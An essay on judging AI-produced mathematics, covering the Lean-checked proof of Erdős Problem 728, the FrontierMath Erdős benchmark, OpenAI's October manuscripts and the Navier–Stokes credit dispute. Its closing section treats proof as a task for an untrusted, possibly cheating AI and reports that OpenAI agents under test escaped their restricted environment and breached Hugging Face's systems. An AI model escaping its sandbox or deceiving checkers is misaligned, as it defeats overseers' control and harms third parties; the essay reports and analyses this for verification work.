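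The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The condition then requires the number of ways to choose k things from m + k to divide the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. This holds for m = 3 and k = 2, since 10 divides 20. It fails for m = 4 and k = 2, since 3 divides 15 but not 70, so 15 does not divide 70.

The rest of the argument treats one prime p at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides the second number equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, when m = 4, the second number is 70. In base 3, 4 is written as 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries, so 3 does not divide 70. The proof therefore needs a single m that produces many carries in every relevant base.

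A number m near a trillion has 40 binary digits. About half of them are 1s, and each 1 causes a carry, so 2 divides the second number about 20 times. For k = 27, which is close to log m, it is enough for 2 to divide the second number as many times as it divides any single one of m + 1, …, m + 27, which is usually four to seven times. The condition always holds for primes above 2k. For the smaller primes, a counting argument shows that the share of numbers between M and 2M that fail for at least one of them tends to zero as M grows.

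### Validity

GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument in ordinary prose, and Barreto passed it to Aristotle, a prover made by Harmonic. In *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an online discussion started by the user cod1r, a Harmonic employee explained that Aristotle can translate a correct English proof into Lean.

Aristotle produced the final Lean proof on 6 January. The same day, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it and put the new version in a public repository. Sothanaphan then turned the Lean proof into prose with ChatGPT, which wrote a large fraction of the words. He rewrote parts and checked everything by hand, to about the standard he would apply to a journal submission. A table in his paper shows where each of the 14 lemmas appears in the Lean file.

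Anyone can rebuild Alexeev's file and test it with Comparator. The table does not cover the stronger theorems in Sothanaphan's appendices. ChatGPT drafted the main one and Sothanaphan edited and checked it, so it has the same support as an ordinary preprint.

### Relevance

In 1975 Erdős and his co-authors required a and b to be larger than εn, for some small fixed ε, and the gap a + b − n to be larger than c log n. They set no upper limit, so the problem as printed has a one-line answer, which is to take a = n. The gap is then b, and the divisibility condition holds because n!·b! divides itself. Since b exceeds εn, the gap is also larger than any multiple of log n once n is large.

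Barreto's proof of 4 January answered one version of the question, though Sothanaphan doesn't specify which. The website's wording of the question was vague at the time. Users discussed what Erdős had meant and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be strengthened to prove the version they had settled on, and the proof of 6 January came from its reply.

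The community agreed on the target when a proof already existed, which is usually a bad sign. Here it did no harm, because they chose a version that the existing proof did not fully answer. The 1975 text also supports their choice. Just before the question, Erdős and his co-authors recall his log n limit, so the natural question is whether the extra factor helps beyond it. Only the upper limit on the gap is a reconstruction. Sothanaphan doesn't mention anyone asking Erdős's co-authors about it.

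Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the problem's page in Formal Conjectures, includes the upper limit. For every sufficiently small ε and every C and C′ with 0 < C < C′, the Lean statement requires one triple (a, b, n) with a gap between C log n and C′ log n. Together these cases require infinitely many solutions, because C′ can be barely above C and no finite collection of triples covers every such choice. A trivial solution can still be enough for particular constants, such as a = n = 10 and b = 3 for ε = 0.01, C = 1 and C′ = 2.

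According to the page, the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended". The main theorem in Alexeev's file is called `erdos_728_fc`, presumably after Formal Conjectures, but a recipient should still use Comparator to confirm the match.

### Novelty

KoishiChan, a user of the site who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. Sothanaphan concludes that AI resolved the problem "with no prior human literature resolving the problem found" but adds that such literature may exist. Tao wrote at the time that "to the best of our knowledge" the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. In August, Quanta Magazine reported that nobody could find earlier work.

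The similar results cover more of the problem than these summaries suggest. In the paragraph before the question, Erdős and colleagues state without proof that, for some constant c > 0, m!·(m + c log m)! divides (2m)! for nearly all m. If a!·b! divides n!, it also divides n! times any other integer, so they already knew the answer for gaps up to a small multiple of log n. Published solutions to a problem that Erdős set in a journal in 1968 imply the same answer. The AI proof adds the larger gaps, for which the extra factor is necessary.

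The closest later work is Pomerance's 2015 paper *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*. It shows that for any fixed k and nearly all m, m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Problem 728 needs k to grow with m, so this was not an earlier solution.

Forum users asked Carl Pomerance about the AI proof, and on 11 January he replied that a modification of his argument should give a similar result. *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance, 2026) then proved the divisibility behind the AI proof for nearly all m and every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)), which eventually exceeds any multiple of log m. This is stronger than the theorem Aristotle proved, though Tao had already noticed that the AI argument could reach gaps of this kind. The AI proof came first and keeps priority, but Pomerance's note shows that an expert could have solved the problem with methods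 from 2015 if asked the right question.

### Attribution

Sothanaphan calls the overall strategy similar to earlier work by Erdős and Pomerance. Both proofs use Kummer's theorem and the fact that the digits of most numbers behave like random digits. Pomerance's note also handles primes above 2k with a step from his 2015 paper, and the AI proof handles them the same way. Nobody has shown whether GPT-5.2 Pro learned the method from that paper, but Pomerance, like Alon, deserves credit either way.

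Accounts differ on who ran the models. Sothanaphan names only Barreto as the operator, while Quanta Magazine credits both Barreto and Liam Price. Sothanaphan thanks some forum participants only by username, so Price may be among them. Quanta also dates the solution to 4 January, the day of the attempt that the forum judged partial.

The claim that the AI worked "autonomously" has the weakest support. For a while, people on the forum believed the second proof relied on a mathematical observation by a person. Barreto said it didn't, and Tao vouched that the result was autonomous, which helped settle the matter. Sothanaphan doesn't say what Tao had seen. He links to his own conversations with ChatGPT, but those are about writing up the proof, not discovering it.

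Even by Barreto's account, people chose the problem, decided which version counted and asked the model to try again. Tao's description, "more or less autonomously" after feedback from the first attempt, is more accurate than "fully autonomously".

### Significance

Tao called the solution a milestone and a sign of "genuine increase in capability", but pointed out that the AI had used existing methods. He also thought the faulty wording was part of the reason nobody had solved the problem before. The years it spent unsolved are therefore weak evidence of its difficulty. He was more interested in how quickly AI tools could now write and rewrite explanations of a proof.

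AI systems solved Problem 729 on 10 January and Problem 401 the next day, and people then noticed that modified versions of the proof for 728 solve both. Sothanaphan derived all three results from one general theorem. The proof was useful beyond its own problem, but its method was largely Pomerance's and the other two problems are closely related to 728. In August, Quanta Magazine called the unit distance result the first historically significant AI proof.

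Problem 728 became famous for being first, but that claim has become less secure since January. Aletheia had solved Problems 652 and 1051 a month before Barreto's post, though its developers published the solutions only afterwards, so 728 was probably not the first by date of discovery. Sothanaphan's description of it as "the first recognized Erdős problem" solved this way is still defensible.

### What may be claimed

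| Question | Who made the judgment | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Lean's kernel, and Sothanaphan for the prose | A public Lean file | Very firm, and anyone can repeat the check |
| Relevance | Users of Bloom's website, including Tao | The 1975 paper | Firm, except that the upper limit on the gap is their reconstruction |
| Novelty | KoishiChan, Tao and others | A search that found only partial or similar results | Provisional, since one overlooked paper could overturn it |
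| Attribution of ideas | Sothanaphan and Pomerance | A comparison of the two proofs | Firm that the methods are close, unknown whether the model copied them |
| Autonomy | Barreto, supported by Tao | Barreto's own account | Dependent on trust in Barreto |
| Significance | Tao | His knowledge of the field and of other AI results | An expert opinion, and a modest one |

No one can truthfully claim more about the result than the following. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean-checked proof that answers Problem 728 as users of Bloom's website reconstructed it. According to Barreto, no person contributed mathematical ideas. The proof's methods are close to Carl Pomerance's, and no earlier full solution has been found so far.

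## Which judgments need a trusted person, and who that can be

For Problem 728, only the claim that the model had worked without human ideas depended on the word of the person who ran it. Other people could check the remaining judgments or form their own opinion. Most AI proofs are like this. A recipient rarely needs to trust the author about anything except how the proof was produced, but usually has to trust somebody else.

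| Question | Who can judge it | What they need | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Anyone, with software | The Lean files, and a formal statement from somebody other than the author | Whether the kernel or Comparator has an undiscovered bug |
| Relevance | Whoever posed the question, or whoever fixed the formal statement before the proof existed | The original question, and enough Lean to read the statement | Whether the question itself contains a slip |
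| Novelty | Searchers other than the author | The literature and plenty of time | Whether they missed something |
| Attribution | Anyone, for ideas in print. Only the producer, for what the model saw and what people told it | Prompts, logs and ideally the training data | Whether the model recalled an idea or worked it out |
| Significance | Specialists with no stake in the result | An explanation they can follow | How useful the result will turn out to be |

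### Moving each judgment away from the author

Jiang and colleagues separate three activities that people call reproducing a result: rebuilding the formal file, running the model again, and working out the argument independently. Rebuilding the file is enough to confirm validity, and anyone who has the file can do it. Running the model again would test a claim about what the model can do. Outsiders can't rerun the model behind OpenAI's recent mathematics, because the company has not released it.

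Whoever fixed the formal statement before a proof existed can judge relevance, and the person who posed the question is a better judge still. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve certain problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. One such problem is choosing yes or no for each variable so that a long list of conditions all hold. According to Inc. Russia, three complexity theorists are examining the disproof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they know what they meant by it. At the group's request, OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version immediately, so anyone else can check validity in the meantime.

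Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions answered in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model posed these questions itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, a reviewer has no person's original question to compare the theorem with, and only has to confirm that the paper and the Lean statement agree. But the reviewer also loses the usual first sign that a result matters, which is that somebody wanted to know the answer.

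The author has no special access to the literature and has a reason to stop searching early, so others are better placed to judge novelty. Provenance is harder for others to judge, because only the person or company that ran the model knows what they typed, which attempts they discarded and what the model looked up. Logs can show this, but a producer can choose which logs to publish. It is safer for an outsider to run the model and have the logs from the start. Even then, only the developer can find out what was in the training data.

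Specialists' judgments of significance are most convincing when made before anyone has a proof. Thomas Bloom made such judgments when he picked the problems for a benchmark. OpenAI chose afterwards for its October release, which contains the results the company judged significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

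### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced the benchmark of 68 conjectures on 1 September. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems then open on his website. He required that a person's solution to each one would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. By his rough estimate, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems at this level. Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, one of Bloom's own subjects.

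Bloom also took responsibility for relevance by choosing or reviewing the formal statements. Fifty came from Formal Conjectures, and AI translated the other 18.

The models worked in containers without network access. Each had one attempt per conjecture, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Only the Lean source of a finished proof left the container, and Comparator checked it in a separate one. Epoch ran every attempt, so it can vouch that nobody helped the model, whereas for Problem 728 only Barreto could. Epoch links to full transcripts of its solutions where it has published them.

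A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, disproving Problem 74 for $218 and proving Problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra also settled Problems 1, 548 and 571. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

Astra had disproved Problem 1 in the official run too. OpenAI had not yet published its prices, so Epoch calculated spending at a cheaper model's rates, and some attempts spent nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and left out the disproof, which had cost $405. An outside tester has little reason to hide such a correction.

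By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, which lists every solution whether or not AI was involved. Many came from OpenAI's October release. The count doesn't give a success rate for any model, because nobody knows how many attempts outsiders made.

The design does less to exclude old solutions that nobody has noticed. Adamczewski and Bloom write that an open problem "has no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce". They also argue that a model whose training data ends before August 2026 cannot have learned a solution, because nobody knew of one then. The latest published cutoff among the models Epoch has tested is June 2026. The cutoff protects against solutions published later, but "open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution, so an overlooked one could be in the training data or among the 476,000 papers that Epoch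 gave the models.

For Problem 1 this is very unlikely. The problem concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and Astra showed that there is no such fraction. The question goes back to 1931, and several mathematicians have published bounds on it, so specialists would almost certainly have recognised an earlier counterexample.

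Problem 74 is a little less secure. The question is whether a network whose linked points must differ in colour can need infinitely many colours, even though any *n* of its points need only two once a few links are removed. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that it can, however slowly the number of removed links grows with *n*. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough. Its argument removes a few links at a time until two colours are enough, then puts them back in stages and repairs the colouring each time. Adamczewski and Bloom call this argument elementary. Astra succeeded in all six attempts, one of which cost $47, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that it found three distinct arguments. A result with several short proofs is more likely to have been found before, so anyone with limited time to search for earlier proofs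 should start with this problem.

A faulty formal statement is another risk. Epoch warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that the 18 new statements may contain errors, and it is seeking further review. In the audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, three were easier than intended. At that rate, about two of the 68 would be too easy, the same number Astra solved in the official run. However, Bloom has studied the arguments for all five of Astra's solutions and explained them informally on his website. He recast the disproof of Problem 1 in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He would very likely have noticed a proof that exploited a loophole.

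Bloom's selection shows that the questions matter, but specialists still have to judge the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and they describe the five proofs as not yet properly "digested".

The benchmark can also miss good mathematics, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. The AI proof about unit distances was 18 pages. According to Epoch, a later formalization took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

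### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, which it described as raw research data. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42 per cent, or about 156. People therefore have to read the proofs of more than 200 results to judge even whether they are valid.

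First Proof, the independent test described earlier, used thirty expert referees for 39 submissions. At the same ratio, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. First Proof also chose problems with short proofs, whereas one of OpenAI's manuscripts is 199 pages long. Bloom complained about long papers that no human has read, meaning the work of people without much mathematical training, but OpenAI has mathematicians on its staff and has now created the same problem on a larger scale.

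Corrections began within a day. The sign error that led to the three withdrawals invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found it, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, its checks caught the error a day late; otherwise, they missed an error that outsiders found almost at once.

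Errors could spread in the same way among other results. Leech and colleagues note that one 62-page manuscript, on whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. A reader who found no flaw in its argument would still have to check those two papers. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

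Other results are in better shape. One concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to how the primes are distributed. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann Hypothesis puts them all at exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had only been able to exclude a narrowing sliver at each edge of this range. The October paper excludes every real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, every one below 1/8. In Lean, the claim for the zeta function alone can be as short as this:

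```
∀ s : ℂ, 7/8 < s.re → riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

A reader has to recognise Mathlib's `riemannZeta` and check that 7/8 is an ordinary fraction here. It is, because Lean compares it with a real number. The formal statement is nine lines long. Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery in it, and somebody else has repeated the check. The result is almost certainly new, since number theorists would have noticed an earlier proof. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis announced in November holds, the part about the zeta function already follows from a stronger theorem, but the October paper also covers a wider family of functions.

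Few of the 372 results are as easy to judge. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Public reports have focused on errors, so it is too early to say how many of the problems had already been solved. Feng and colleagues spent longer searching for earlier solutions to a handful of problems than on any other stage of their work, and a search here would have to cover hundreds.

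Readers disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recounts that a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

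The Lean files are not much help to someone who wants to follow an argument. Aryal found that 40 per cent of the OpenAI proofs he measured are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. Intermediate claims normally help a reader by breaking a proof into steps, but many of these serve no purpose.

OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did estimate the computing power and said it had posed about 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants it to publish the ones the model didn't solve, too. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of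 the proofs, along with short summaries of the model's attempts. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, reports that there were no prompts. On either account, an outsider can't trace where the ideas in most of the manuscripts came from.

The advisory group has not endorsed the findings. Its independence is also open to question, because Business Standard reports that OpenAI formed it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and explanations in future releases.

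### The Navier–Stokes proof and the paper that came with it

OpenAI announced on 8 September that its model had shown that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down after a finite time. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the result for 88 hours, and that the company described it on a press call before publishing the proof. OpenAI later released a paper and Lean files, which it described as formalizations of the paper's results.

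*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and concludes that the Lean files are not a faithful translation. It concentrates on an estimate in Lemma 8.6, and reports that the Lean code often has stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. A lemma with stronger conditions covers fewer cases, so Lean can accept it even if the more general lemma in the paper is false. For example, Lean would accept a correct proof that half of every multiple of 4 is even, but it is false that half of every even number is even, since half of 6 is 3.

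Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) credits the study to a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean files and ignore the paper. A mathematician who wants to know *why* solutions break down will read the paper, but Lean has not checked that argument, so a person who understands it has to read it through and check it.

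There is also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related problems, allege that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denies this. Both sides have published Lean proofs, but these can't settle the dispute, because two groups can arrive at similar steps independently, and a proof that looks different may still have started from somebody else's idea.

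The evidence would be in records of who had access to the data, and in the prompts and logs from the start of the project, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates to 1 September. OpenAI holds the records of its own work. An auditor both sides accept could examine them without making anyone's unpublished research public. According to Axios, the dispute also raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

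Another announcement left outsiders with even less to check. On 26 October, the day of the Exponential Time Hypothesis claim, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. According to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. This caution spares other people from reading a wrong proof. But validity is normally the one thing people can judge without trusting anybody, and until the proof is released, everyone else has to take even that on trust.

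### How much machines can take over

Some users only need to know that a proof is valid. Suppose a mathematician needs an inequality as one step in a longer proof. She states it in Lean herself, a model proves it, and Comparator accepts the proof. She knows what she meant and doesn't claim that the inequality is new or important, so she has no reason to care who or what produced the proof. Her statement might contain a mistake. If the longer proof is also in Lean, she will probably notice when she tries to use the inequality, but if it is in prose, nothing will alert her. And if she later announces the inequality as a discovery, she will have to answer the questions about novelty and credit.

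Others want AI to take over the searching and refereeing as well. The best argument for this is volume, since nobody will recruit 555 referees for a single release. In October 2025, Tao already considered literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Quanta Magazine reports that Liam Price, who helped find the proof for Problem 1196, gives a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeats this until the solution looks workable. He still finds mathematicians to verify the outcome.

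A machine referee is most useful when it reports something that a person can check. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the concern about Lemma 8.6, and anyone can check that concern by comparing the lemma with the Lean code. GPT-5.6 Sol was less helpful when Lee asked it about the October release. It called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", but she doesn't report that it located an error. A reviewer given only that verdict would still have to read the work to check it.

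A report that finds no errors is weaker still because, like an empty literature search, it gives a person nothing to check. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a model's written criticism doesn't have the standing of a proof assistant's check. A score from a program that estimates how well a Lean statement matches its source doesn't have that standing either, though it may save reviewers time. So machines can do most of the searching, and their objections deserve attention, but a person still has to decide how much to trust them when they find nothing.

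A third view is that people must remain accountable for whatever the machines produce. When OpenAI published ten results in August, it took responsibility for their correctness but argued that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that this approach still led to accusations of misconduct. The October corrections are evidence that a company can be accountable in one sense, since the company withdrew or repaired 17 manuscripts within days.

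OpenAI told Hansen's team only that its models *may* have produced two proofs, so apparently nobody at OpenAI had compared the paper with the Lean files closely enough to know. Someone who takes responsibility for a proof has to be able to answer questions about it, and understanding a proof that well takes time. The advisory group described the October release as the start of a process of human understanding, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The theorists examining the Exponential Time Hypothesis claim have asked how to credit researchers who verify and explain AI results, since few people will be able to spend time on this work if it earns no credit.

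### Proof as a job for an AI that nobody trusts

A person who relies on an AI's answer usually has to believe that the system is competent and is not trying to mislead them. Proof appears to be an exception. Epoch argues that as long as the problem statement is formalized correctly, people can be confident in any AI solution that passes Lean's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom write that "an accepted proof is a proof". On this view, proving theorems is an ideal job for an untrusted AI because the checker makes its honesty irrelevant.

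The argument is strong for the theorem itself. Epoch's tests assume a model that tries to cheat, which is the case Comparator is designed for. If the kernel is sound and the statement is correct, even a dishonest model can only prove a true theorem or fail.

The argument also applies to other results that are easy to check. A counterexample, a reference to an older solution and a precisely located error can all come from a system that nobody trusts. Bloom and his colleagues had to trust GPT-5 very little in October 2025, because they could read the papers it had found.

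A proof checker's guarantee doesn't cover the prose that comes with a proof, a model's report that it found no earlier solution, or the formal statement, which still needs an author the recipient trusts. And if the model chooses which theorems to prove, the kernel can confirm that they are all true, but people still have to spend time finding out which are worth having.

The check also covers only the finished proof, not what the AI did while working on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their restricted environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to ETV Bharat. An agent that did something similar while looking for a proof could still hand in a valid one. To guard against this, Epoch cuts off the network as well as checking the proof. Someone who receives only the Lean file has to ask whoever ran the model what else it did.
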